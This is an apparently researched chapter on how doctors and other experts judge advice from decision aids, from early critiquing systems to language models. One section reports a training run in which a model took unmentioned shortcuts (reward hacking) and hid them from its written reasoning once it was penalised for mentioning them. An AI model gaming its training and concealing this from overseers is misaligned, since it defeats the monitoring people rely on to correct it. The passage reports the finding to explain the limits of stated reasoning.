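In a footnote to the article on the imaginary computer consultant, Woods divides how people filter advice into two components. Sensitivity is a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong. The response criterion is how much evidence the person needs before accepting or rejecting advice, given what is at stake. A doctor who rejects a lot of advice may have a strict criterion but little ability to tell which advice is wrong.

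Both measures come from signal detection theory, a way of analysing how people pick out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used their approach to study how people take advice. In the notation above, sensitivity d′ and criterion c are

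d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½[z(h) + z(f)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, with z(.5) = 0. A positive c means that the person tends to reject advice, and a negative c that the person tends to accept it. The person in the table has a d′ of 1.05 and a c of 0.

If this person's sensitivity stays the same, a more lenient criterion would help. With the 70% aid, the best criterion accepts about 96% of the right advice and 75% of the wrong advice. By objecting only when the advice looks very bad, the person raises their score from 66% to 71%, about one point more than the aid scores alone. With the 95% system, the best criterion gives only two or three more right answers in 10,000 cases than the system alone. Any larger gain would require better sensitivity.

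Berger and colleagues estimated both quantities from ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrests. When the AI contradicted a person's own answer, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. These averages correspond to a d′ of only about .4, which means that people were poor at telling good advice from bad, even though they rejected most of the bad advice.

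In 1,000 cases, the AI would contradict people about 340 times, and it would be right in about 210 of those cases and wrong in about 130. At the rates above, people end up right in about 175 of the 340. They would have been right in about 210 if they had always switched to the AI's answer. These averages combine very different tasks, and many of the participants were not professionals. Other recent measurements vary. Experts in *EduPanel* (2026), who checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos, flagged 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct outputs, a ratio of 4.4. People in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) rejected 39% of wrong suggestions and 23% of right ones, a ratio of 1.7.

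An explanation that helps an expert find a faulty step should raise sensitivity, while one that merely persuades makes the criterion more lenient. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that in several earlier studies, explanations led people to accept more advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Accuracy alone cannot reveal this, because accepting more advice also raises accuracy when most of the advice is right. Berger and colleagues looked at 16 sets of results in which the AI gave explanations and found no clear overall change in either sensitivity or criterion.

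The confidence a program displays can also shift the criterion. In *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making*, people accepted or rejected an automated diagnosis of faults in a computer network. When the program displayed higher confidence, they looked at less information before deciding and accepted its diagnosis more often, including when it was wrong. Relying on the displayed confidence is reasonable if it is accurate, but a person who does so is hardly checking the program independently.

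In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. With the kinds of assistance they tested, people corrected fewer of the AI's errors even when their overall accuracy rose. A more lenient criterion for accepting the AI's advice would have this effect.

### When the person and the system make the same mistakes

So far u has been a single number, but it depends on which cases the person gets wrong. Take the 70% aid again, with a person who is right in 60% of all cases, accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong, and works through each rejected case afresh. (Lehner and colleagues make a similar comparison but change the person's accuracy along the way, so these figures keep it fixed.)

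If the person's errors are independent of the aid's, the person is right in 60% of the 42 rejected cases:

.49 + .42 × .6 = .742

This beats the aid's 70%. Now suppose the person is right only where the aid is also right, in 60 of its 70 good cases and none of its 30 bad ones. Rejecting wrong advice then achieves nothing, because the person has no better answer. Rejecting right advice still does some harm:

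.49 + .21 × (60 ÷ 70) = .67

At the other extreme, a person who was right in all 30 cases where the aid's advice was bad, and in 30 of the others, would reach .79. The person's accuracy and discrimination are the same in all three calculations.

Independent errors are hard to achieve even on purpose. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986) with 27 independently developed versions of a program. In a million tests of each version, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs are harder, whoever writes the program. The paper also cites evidence that tumours which radiologists find difficult to diagnose on mammograms are difficult for AI as well.

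The data from Berger and colleagues fit this. They looked at cases where one person and the AI disagreed, and at how a second person who had not seen the AI's answer would have answered. The second person was right in 71% of these cases when the AI was right, but in only 47% when the AI was wrong. Letting the second person settle disagreements still beat giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average, because nobody had to judge the advice. This required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

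Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure how often clinicians and a language model are wrong on the same cases before they adopt the model. Clinicians would diagnose a set of cases without help, and the model would diagnose the same set. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 95 and the model in 75. Both are wrong in 15 cases, compared with about 7 if their errors were independent. The clinician is therefore wrong in 20% of the cases where the model is wrong, and in about 9% of the rest.

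Such an audit would need many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the overlap in errors exceeds 1.2 times what independence would predict. At the error rates in the example, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The overlap can also grow once the clinician and model work together. In one trial they cite, the model's answer included all of the clinician's listed diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, but in 3% when it answered first.

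### Users who understood how the system worked

An expert who knows how a system reaches its conclusions might be better at recognising where it goes wrong. *User-Interaction with Self-Learning Systems* (Tolcott, Lehner and Mullin, 1989) describes how Lehner and Zirk tested something close to this in 1987. A person and an expert system had to solve problems together, because neither had all the data. Some participants learned how the system reasoned through general instruction about inference networks (diagrams of how evidence supports conclusions), a picture of one and a simple worked example, while others learned nothing about it. Lehner and Zirk also varied whether the person's own method matched the system's.

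Participants who understood the system did better whether or not their method matched the system's. Among them, those whose method differed from the system's did better than those whose method matched. Different methods may lead to different mistakes, and a person who understands both methods can make use of that. But the participants had learned a fairly simple task in a short training session and had none of an experienced professional's settled habits.

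In a follow-up study, Tolcott and colleagues tested eight US Air Force specialists who choose targets for air strikes. A simulated expert system ranked enemy airbases, and the specialists had to identify the factors behind its top choices. All eight heard a briefing on the system, and four also received a one-page summary of its steps. Those four together identified 111 of 172 factors correctly, and the other four identified 96. The difference was not statistically significant, and individual scores ranged from 17 to 37 out of 43. The task tested whether the specialists understood the advice, which is only a first step towards telling whether it is wrong.

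The specialists typically chose their own targets and then asked why the system's were different. Some disputed the system's values. It ranked targets by how many enemy flights an attack would prevent per aircraft sent, but one specialist thought the aim should be to do as much damage as possible. Tolcott and colleagues recommend displays that show the expert's choice beside the system's and break both scores into their parts, so that the expert can quickly find the source of a disagreement.

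### What a count of right answers leaves out

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If accepting wrong advice does K times as much harm as replacing right advice with a wrong answer, the threshold falls by a factor of K. With the 95% system and a K of 10, it falls from 12.7 to about 1.3. This might apply when the system advises that a patient has no infection, because missing an infection could be fatal, while an unnecessary antibiotic usually does little harm. If the unnecessary treatment is the more dangerous mistake, the threshold rises. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) includes these harms when setting the best criterion, and defines over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes.

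The formula also treats p, u, h and f as constant. An expert who keeps diagnosing cases may learn where the system fails, while one who always accepts its advice may lose the skill to notice its failures, as Woods feared. The formula leaves out accountability too. A doctor who accepts everything may have to justify a treatment without having considered it.

Lastly, an objection can lead someone to repair the system, which improves its advice in later cases. After scoring the Air Force specialists' answers, Tolcott and colleagues noticed that the targeting system gave a high value to attacking unsheltered aircraft whenever a base had only one or two of them, which made no sense. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists similar faults in hospital software. One alert about suicidal patients responded to any diagnosis such as depression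 in the patient's problem list, instead of to the reason for admission.

An expert can ask for a system to be repaired without overriding its advice, as TEIRESIAS allowed. A doctor who doubts a system that is right 95% of the time could follow its advice for the current patient and still report the doubt. A mistaken report takes some of the maintainers' time but does not harm the patient, so a doctor needs much weaker evidence to report a doubt than to override the advice.

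## Systems that let the expert answer first

The Air Force specialists whom Tolcott and colleagues tested typically chose their own targets before asking why the system had ranked others higher. With a critiquing system, the expert must answer first. The expert enters the facts of the case and a proposed answer, and the program comments on that answer. Woods thought this arrangement more promising than having the person filter a machine's solutions.

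*Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006) surveyed these programs for Canada's defence research agency. Most worked in medicine or engineering design, and the most familiar examples are spelling and grammar checkers. A critiquing system can be useful with much less knowledge than it would need to solve the problem itself, just as a spelling checker can mark a misspelt word without being able to write a sentence. One study found that HYDRA, which commented on kitchen designs, helped both amateur and expert designers even though it had only 24 rules.

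Some critiquing systems work out their own answer and comment where the expert's answer differs. This works poorly when a case has several good answers. Specialists in MYCIN's blind test often rejected one another's prescriptions, so a program that compared every prescription with its own would regularly object to treatment that other experts would defend. Users may also start working the way the program does, because imitating it is the surest way to avoid comments.

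Other systems only check the expert's answer for known faults, without producing one of their own. JANUS, another kitchen design program, looked for units that were badly placed relative to each other. Such a program leaves the expert free to choose among good answers, but it finds only the faults that someone has listed.

An early medical example is ATTENDING, which Miller (1983) describes in *Medical Plan-Analysis*. It commented on a doctor's plan for anaesthesia, and Miller was trying it out in teaching residents. He wanted to avoid a program that in effect tells physicians how to practise medicine. According to Irandoust, ATTENDING broke the doctor's plan into goals and subgoals and assessed each from the top down, using solutions it generated itself. Its comments dealt mainly with risks and the trade-offs between them.

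A patient with asthma may need an emergency operation soon after a meal. A tube in the windpipe helps keep stomach contents out of the lungs, but it can set off an asthma attack. If the doctor plans to use the tube, the system's comment on risks would include the possible attack and perhaps a way to make it less likely. The doctor could then weigh one harm against the other, which MYCIN's tetracycline rule did not allow.

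Miller's method judged each choice by its own risks. By the early 1990s, nobody had tried to build a program that could judge a plan as a whole, including how one choice may change the risk of another. Miller also concluded that critiquing needs a narrow subject, and applied the technique to high blood pressure, a smaller field than anaesthesia.

### ONCOCIN's critiques

ONCOCIN, the Stanford program for chemotherapy, originally gave its advice first and prompted doctors to justify any change to a recommended dose, however small. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives the example of a different pill size, which might alter the dose slightly but be more convenient for the patient. Agreeing with the program therefore took less effort than disagreeing.

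The team asked its cancer specialists to give a range for each drug within which a change of dose was insignificant, and the program stopped requesting reasons for changes within that range. The team also made the program recommend the dose from the patient's previous visit if it was still acceptable. This avoided pointless arguments, but it made the advice less independent. A doctor who saw the familiar dose might take it as confirmation of the earlier prescription, when the program had only repeated it.

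Langlotz and Shortliffe (1983), whom Irandoust quotes, reported that doctors using ONCOCIN complained most often about having to override its suggestions, even though a doctor's plan might differ only slightly from the program's. They therefore adapted ONCOCIN so that the doctor entered a treatment plan first. The program then compared that plan with its own and produced a critique explaining only the significant differences.

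The program compares the plans level by level, starting with the most general decision. In an invented example, a patient with lymphoma has a low white cell count. The doctor and ONCOCIN choose the same three drugs. A difference of up to 10% from the program's dose counts as insignificant.

| Part of the plan | Doctor's plan | ONCOCIN's plan | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | Drugs A, B and C | Drugs A, B and C | None |
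| Dose of A | 100 mg | 95 mg | None |
| Dose of B | 40 mg | 30 mg | Explains the lower dose |
| Dose of C | 2 mg | 2 mg | None |

The doctor and the program chose the same combination, so the program goes on to compare doses. If the combinations had differed, comparing doses would have made little sense, and the comment would have dealt with the combination instead. The doctor's dose of A is about 5% above the program's, perhaps because the tablets come in 50 mg sizes, and the program accepts it. The dose of B is 33% higher, and the program's comment is that ONCOCIN would cut the usual 40 mg by a quarter because of the low white cell count.

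According to Irandoust, doctors could then select a term from a menu and follow the rules behind a comment as far as they wished. The doctor in the example might know that the lymphoma has spread to the bone marrow, where blood cells form. In that case, the disease may be causing the low count, and a full dose could be right. In the original design, this doctor would have had to change the doses of both A and B. Now the doctor has only one disagreement to consider, about an assumption that he or she is well placed to judge.

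The ranges are value judgements, because somebody had to decide how much extra drug is too little to mention. A frail patient might tolerate a 5% excess less well than the specialists assumed, but the doctor would see no comment and might not know that the plans differed. The new design also addressed a complaint about annoyance, but whether less annoyed doctors catch more errors has to be tested separately.

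### Identifying antibodies in blood

Philip Smith, an engineer at Ohio State University, and several colleagues ran such tests with people who work in blood banks. As Smith explains in *Computers to aid blood typing*, a technologist has to find out which antibodies a patient's blood contains before matching it with a donor's. There are more than 400 unusual antibodies. Fewer than one person in ten has one, but if the technologist misses it, the patient may receive blood that triggers a rejection response.

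The technologist adds some of the patient's serum, the liquid part of the blood, to test cells whose surface molecules, or antigens, are known. A reaction means that the serum contains an antibody against at least one antigen on the cell. If there is no reaction, antibodies against the antigens on that cell are probably absent. Real panels are larger, but three invented cells are enough to show the difficulty:

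| Test cell | Antigens on the cell | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E, K and S | Yes |
| 2 | E | Yes |
| 3 | S | No |

Cell 3 rules out anti-S, an antibody against S. Anti-E explains both reactions, so a technologist might report it and stop. But the patient may also have anti-K. The only cell with K also carries E, so it would react with or without anti-K. To find out, the technologist has to test another cell that carries K but not E. In *Design concepts underlying the use of an expert system*, Smith, Obradovich and colleagues (1998) describe this masking of one antibody by another as a typical problem of the task, along with unreliable data.

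Irandoust lists the five kinds of check made by the group's program, the Antibody Identification Assistant (AIDA). The right-hand column applies them to the invented case.

| What AIDA checked for | Example |
|---|---|
| A wrong step | Ruling out anti-K, although no result excludes it |
| A missed step | Leaving anti-S open, although cell 3 excludes it |
| An incomplete procedure | Reporting anti-E without testing further for anti-K |
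| An answer that does not fit the results | Reporting anti-K alone, which leaves the reaction of cell 2 unexplained |
| An improbable answer | Reporting anti-E alone in an Rh-negative patient, which is very rare |

If the patient has only anti-E, a technologist who reported it without testing for anti-K would be right by luck, and AIDA could still object to the procedure. TEIRESIAS would not have looked for a fault, because its search began only when an expert rejected the result. AIDA's last check is also useful to an expert, because it covers how common each answer is in patients of a certain kind, which the panel cannot show.

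AIDA monitored technologists while they worked, so they could correct a mistake before building on it. Irandoust cites an experiment in which designers had to request a program's comments, and often did so only after putting a lot of work into a poor solution, when it was hard to change. But professional designers found that programs that commented unasked could interrupt them at the wrong moment.

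### Criticism compared with automation

A program that can check these steps can also carry them out. It could strike out every antibody that the results exclude and save the technologist some tedious work. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues compared the two uses in a pilot study with 32 certified medical technologists (*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, 2020). One version completed subtasks on request, while the other left them to the technologists and commented on how they did them. The version that completed subtasks led to 29% more errors.

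The article appeared online in 2020, but the experiment is much older. Irandoust reported the 29% figure in 2006 and cites a 1993 conference paper by Guerlain on what seems to be the same comparison.

Irandoust also reports that the two versions did not differ significantly in cases the program could handle, and that the 29% rise came in a case beyond the program's knowledge. Irandoust attributes these details to a 1995 paper, but that paper compares critiquing with no support at all, so the attribution is probably mistaken. If the details are right, critiquing helped because it did less damage when the program lacked the knowledge a case required.

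Suppose a patient has a weak antibody that sometimes fails to react. The program treats every missing reaction as proof that an antibody is absent. When asked to rule out antibodies, it strikes out ten at once, including the one the patient has, and the technologist has to notice that one mistake in the list. Technologists who do this step themselves may keep the weak antibody, and the program then comments that the results exclude it. The comment is equally wrong, but it concerns a single antibody that the technologist has already thought about.

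Knowing the program's method did not solve the problem. In the 1993 paper, technologists at every level of competence made more errors with the partly automated version in such cases. Guerlain thought some lacked the knowledge to see that the program's strategy was unsuitable. Others used a similar strategy themselves and may have misjudged what the program was doing because it gave no running comments. Those who knew as much as the program may have relied on it too much. These interpretations suggest that regular comments can teach an expert how a program reasons and so make its mistakes easier to recognise.

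The pilot was small, and the 29% figure is ambiguous. If it is a difference in percentage points and each version had 16 users, it amounts to four or five people. If, for example, eight users made an error with the automated version and three with the critiquing version, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. With a split of five against none, chance would do so only about one time in 23. If the 29% is instead a relative increase, 18 errors against 14 would produce it.

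Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, report firmer evidence that critiquing is better than no help. One group of technologists worked through four cases with the critiquing system, and another worked through them without decision support. The group with the system had a significantly lower misdiagnosis rate (p < .000005).

A small p-value does not measure how large the benefit was. The comparison also does not show how much of the benefit came from letting the technologists answer first, because a program that named the antibodies at the start might have reduced their errors too. The pilot comes closer to testing the effect of order, but its automated version only completed intermediate steps. Together the studies provide good evidence for critiquing in blood banks, but weaker evidence that experts in general should always commit to an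 answer before they see advice.

### Advice before or after the expert's own answer

Experts who see a system's advice first may never form an answer of their own, whereas those who answer first can at least see when the advice differs from theirs. In the ECG experiment by Tsai and colleagues, the computer's interpretation was visible from the start. The 2026 analysis by Berger and colleagues covers what people did when an AI contradicted an answer they had already given. Both studies give some idea of how often people accepted advice that differed from their own judgement.

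For the ECGs this takes a small calculation. Without the computer's wrong interpretation, residents gave the wrong answer in 34.6% of cases, and with it in 67.7%. Of the 65.4% who would otherwise have avoided the error, the interpretation therefore won over

(67.7 − 34.6) ÷ 65.4 = .51

The same calculation for correct interpretations gives .32.

| | Advice visible from the start (Tsai and colleagues) | Own answer first (Berger and colleagues) |
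|---|---|---|
| Took up right advice | 32% | 34% |
| Took up wrong advice | 51% | 20% |

The comparison is too rough to establish that answering first protects people from wrong advice without making them less willing to accept right advice, although the figures fit that pattern. The ECG figures are net changes in group averages, so they hide people who moved in the opposite direction. The two columns also come from different people doing different tasks. A proper test would give the same experts comparable cases, showing the advice before they answer in some and after in others.

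Experts probably also need to remember their first answer for it to help them. Rosbach and colleagues tested pathologists who had made their own estimates at least two weeks before seeing the AI's, and the pathologists still gave up some correct estimates after inaccurate advice. A forgotten answer is a useful record for researchers, but the expert can't use it to notice that the advice differs.

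When the expert answers first, the program can also become less independent. In the trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a language model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses far more often when it answered second than when it answered first. A clinician may therefore mistake a repetition of their own answer for a second opinion. ONCOCIN used its rules to produce its own plan for comparison, apart from the doses it carried over from earlier visits. A language model would similarly have to record its answer before it receives the clinician's, so that both sides keep the benefit of independent errors.

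### Time, and experts without an answer

A critiquing system saves the expert little work, because the expert still has to solve the whole case. An oncologist who chooses the treatment anyway may spend only the extra time it takes to read a comment, but a technologist who could have left the tedious steps to a program loses the time that automation would have saved. If AIDA's automated version was just as safe in the cases it could handle, a blood bank using the critiquing version spends that extra time on every ordinary case for the sake of the few unusual ones. This can be worthwhile when a missed antibody endangers a patient, but it is less so when the problem is a fault in a photocopier.

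People in a hurry may also skip their own answer, as the judges in MYCIN's blind test could have done, or give one without much thought. A doctor who must enter a diagnosis before seeing the advice can type the first plausible one. The program can then critique that diagnosis, but the doctor has not formed an independent opinion.

Some experts have no answer to give, and Stanford built MYCIN for doctors who would often have had none. Irandoust cites Mezher and colleagues, who considered critiquing most useful to people already competent at a task, or to less advanced users if the task is well structured. A critiquing system mostly reminds experts of things they know but have overlooked, though it can also teach them something. A beginner who gets every step wrong would receive a long list of objections instead of a diagnosis.

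Even a tentative answer can help, though, if it includes a possibility the program has not considered. In the imagined case of the scalded man, a doctor who proposed *Pseudomonas* to a critiquing version of MYCIN would have given it a reason to ask about the sores on his legs. If the doctor had proposed *E. coli* and gentamicin, the program would have made the same mistake and raised no objection, which would have looked like independent agreement.

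### Defending one's own answer

People who have committed to an answer may defend it instead of checking it. Irandoust describes an experiment by Klaczynski and colleagues (1997) in which people readily accepted information that supported their beliefs, but closely analysed information that threatened those beliefs and often found a way to refute it. Such scrutiny is valuable if the program is wrong, but it also helps an expert who is wrong to defend the mistake.

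The analysis by Berger and colleagues suggests that this is a substantial drawback. When the AI correctly contradicted them, people kept their own wrong answer 66% of the time. Stubbornness doesn't explain all of these cases, since many people could not tell that the advice was better. But reaching a diagnosis independently doesn't help the patient if the diagnosis is wrong.

Silverman, who studied critiquing systems in the early 1990s, suggested using some of them before the expert settles on an answer. Before the work begins, a program might remind a technologist to consider masked antibodies, and it might comment on the result afterwards. The reminder does not give the technologist an answer to copy, so the first answer should keep most of the independence that makes it valuable. However, the reminder could still direct attention towards the problems on the program's list and away from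 others.

How people receive criticism also depends on its subject. Kuilboer and colleagues (1998), whose study Irandoust describes, had human reviewers act as a critiquing system for general practitioners. Most of their comments concerned the drugs prescribed or the treatment strategy, and the doctors rated the comments very favourably. But in some cases a doctor agreed that a comment was relevant and strongly disagreed with its content. The researchers could not tell whether these doctors had good medical reasons or were reluctant to take advice. The same uncertainty affects any count that treats rejected comments as errors by the expert.

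### When the program's criticism is wrong

Kuilboer and colleagues also tested how missing information affects a critic's comments. Over 87 visits, the reviewers asked for further details 90 times, and the doctors could answer 64% of these requests. With the added information, the reviewers left 74% of their comments unchanged, altered the other 26% and added 15 new ones. Most of the criticism was therefore sound enough without the details, but for about one comment in four, the doctor would have had to notice that the critic was missing something. The reviewers were people, who can probably guess a missing fact better than a program can.

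A program can ask for the missing facts, at the price of more interruptions. It can also comment less often, and then it will miss more errors. The balance depends on how good the expert already is. Take a technologist who gets 90 cases out of 100 right, and a program that objects to 8 of the 10 wrong answers and to 9 of the 90 right ones. If the technologist corrects 6 of the wrong answers and spoils 2 of the right ones, the result is

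90 + 6 − 2 = 94

The technologist gains four cases, even though more than half of the 17 objections were mistaken. If a colleague who gets 98 cases right uses the same program, it will object to one or two wrong answers and nearly ten right ones, so about six in seven objections will be mistaken. The colleague will soon learn to dismiss them, including the occasional one that matters. A threshold for differences worth mentioning, like ONCOCIN's, helps most with such experts, but whoever sets it can't know in advance which small difference will matter.

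A program's mistaken objection can still be useful if it prompts the expert to explain why they disagree. Sumner and colleagues (1997) found that experienced designers often explained their decisions when they disagreed with a program's criticism. Ramachandran and Wilkins (1997) proposed collecting such explanations to find what was missing or wrong in the program's knowledge. For example, when the oncologist explains that they kept drug B at its full dose because the lymphoma had reached the bone marrow, they describe an exception that the dosing rule lacks. ONCOCIN's users had resented giving reasons for choosing a different pill size, so a program should ask for explanations only when the difference matters.

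## Doctors checking advice from language models

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. A doctor who disagrees with one can explain why in ordinary words and get a reply to that particular objection, which was not possible with MYCIN. The model can discuss almost any patient, including facts that nobody thought to write a rule for. But it has no list of rules to inspect and keeps no rule trace. If the doctor asks why it recommended a drug, it generates the reasons in the same way as the recommendation, and they may not match what produced the recommendation.

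### What a doctor can ask

Suppose the scalded man's doctor consults a language model instead of MYCIN. The doctor describes him in a paragraph that mentions the dark sores on his legs, and the model recommends gentamicin for *E. coli* and similar bacteria.

The doctor can question the assumptions by asking which facts the advice depends on. If the answer is that the burn made no difference, the doctor can check by leaving out the burn and asking again in a new conversation, much as MYCIN's users did with CHANGE. But a language model's answer to the same question can vary between runs. If the full description produces gentamicin in only seven runs out of ten, a different drug in a single run without the burn is weak evidence that the burn mattered. The doctor would have to run both versions several times, and few doctors on a ward have time for that.

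Doctors can discuss values more easily with a language model than with MYCIN, whose certainty factors could combine the chance of *Pseudomonas* with the harm of missing it. The doctor can ask the model to treat the two separately. Since gentamicin can damage the kidneys, the doctor can also ask what the model would recommend if the man's kidneys were already weak. Any probabilities in the reply need checking against the laboratory's records or a guideline. Once the value judgement is explicit, the doctor and the patient can decide whether they share it without consulting those sources.

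How a language model reached its advice is harder to question. The doctor can ask which diagnoses the model left out and which findings would help tell them apart. If the model replies that such sores can be a sign of *Pseudomonas* in the blood, the doctor can look up the claim and examine the sores again. The reply can be useful without reflecting how the model reached its first answer, so it isn't evidence that the model had considered *Pseudomonas* and rejected it. MYCIN's history tree, by contrast, recorded which rules had failed.

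To dispute the result, the doctor can ask the model for the strongest argument against gentamicin, or for a new answer. According to *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), what clinicians type can push a model towards bad advice as well as good, so a doctor who wants an independent opinion should describe the patient without naming the suspected disease. A laboratory culture, or a colleague who hasn't seen the model's answer, is a better check than getting the same answer from the model twice.

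A doctor treating one patient needs only a sound argument for the model's answer, even if the model reached it another way. But anyone trying to predict which other patients the model will get wrong needs to know how it actually reached its answer. A model that relied on age, like one in Jabbour's experiment, could give good clinical reasons for diagnosing pneumonia in one patient and still overdiagnose it in patients over 80.

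### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This generated text resembles a rule trace and can influence the answer, but it may omit other things that influenced the answer.

Google discovered by accident how training can widen this gap. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well on a task without doing it properly) also affected a model's written reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts 61% less in its reasoning, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

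Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's safety card for the model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 by the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

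This was one small run, unconnected with any model in Google's products, and the safety card's account does not mention medical tasks. At the end of the run, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts, so a careful reader would have caught many of them. But a doctor cannot tell from the text whether training has taught a model to leave things out, so a full page of plausible reasoning is weak evidence that nothing else influenced the advice.

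Future models may also write out less of their reasoning, leaving doctors fewer steps to check and dispute. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets a model work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps.

Doctors can check a language model's cited sources more easily than its reasoning, because they can read the sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and passes the ten best passages to a language model. The model answers from those passages and lists the ones it used. Three physicians judged the listed passages for each of 192 questions. For about a fifth of the questions,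 the majority found that no listed passage supported the answer.

The model was still right on 65.8% of the questions without a supporting passage. Those answers probably came largely from what it had learned in training, although it had instructions to use only the passages. If so, its list of sources was a poor guide to the real grounds for these correct answers.

### Planted errors and trained doctors

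Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training helps doctors resist bad advice. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual resources.

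Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. The researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations given to the others. The trial's registry entry, which MedPath reproduces, describes these errors as subtle but recognisable to trained doctors. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

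| | Unaltered advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The reasoning score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Three physicians assigned it without knowing who had received which advice. The effect of a wrong recommendation was probably larger than the difference in the table, because half of the cases in the second group had sound advice. If the errors did harm only in the cases that contained them, they lowered the reasoning score in those cases by about 28 points.

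The trial provides strong evidence that doctors can still be misled by a model's mistakes after taking a course of this kind. It cannot show whether the course helped, since all the participants had taken it. Like the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, it also had no unaided answers for comparison, so part of the gap between the groups may be due to help that the first group received and the second did not.

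### Trials in which the model helped

A companion trial by the same team shows how large that help can be. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians with similar training diagnosed up to six cases using conventional resources, either alone or with a language model. LUMS, the Lahore university where several of the researchers work, says the model was GPT-4o. Physicians with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about the same time per case.

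GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so on average they would have scored higher by copying its answers. But LUMS reports that physicians outperformed the model in 31% of cases, which involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the model seemed to have missed. A doctor's objections are useful in those cases, because copying the model's answers would have produced worse results.

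*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant improvement when physicians in family, internal or emergency medicine could use GPT-4. The Pakistani trial may have found a larger benefit partly because it included training and partly because its comparison group scored low, which left more room for improvement.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials with better results. In one, also by Goh's team, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In the other, by Everett and colleagues, physicians improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, though they did not clearly do better than the AI alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most of the randomised evidence comes from written cases. These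 already contain the relevant facts, but a doctor with a real patient has to find them before any adviser can use them.

The benefit seems to be greatest when doctors work outside their usual field. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), primary care physicians planned treatment for 200 cases before and after seeing AI advice. In specialist cases, the share of plans that followed the guidelines rose from 30.2% to 60.4%. The physicians left 7.5% of their specialist plans unchanged, compared with 22.1% of their plans for ordinary clinic cases. Revising more of the specialist plans is sensible if the advice is good, but it also means the physicians were most ready to change their plans where they were least able to recognise a mistake.

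### Experience

Doctors with less experience gain more from good advice. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke treatment, reports that support from language models raised the share of correct decisions from 60.0% to 84.6% among nonspecialists and from 66.7% to 83.3% among junior specialists. The gain among expert specialists was small enough that it could be due to chance, probably because they had little room to improve.

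*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar levelling among 28 physicians, from recent graduates of residency to consultant haematologists. The more senior specialists did better at first, but the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant after everyone had seen a model's list of candidate diagnoses. The study had only seven physicians in each group and five cases, so this doesn't prove that the groups had become equal. If they had, the juniors would benefit, but safety might suffer, because consultants who answer like everyone else are less likely to catch the model's mistakes.

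Wrong advice also affects less experienced people more. Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, with a dermatology tool that explained its diagnoses in fluent language. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that these explanations improved accuracy among members of the public by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, and the physicians' accuracy held steady even when a wrong diagnosis came with a convincing explanation.

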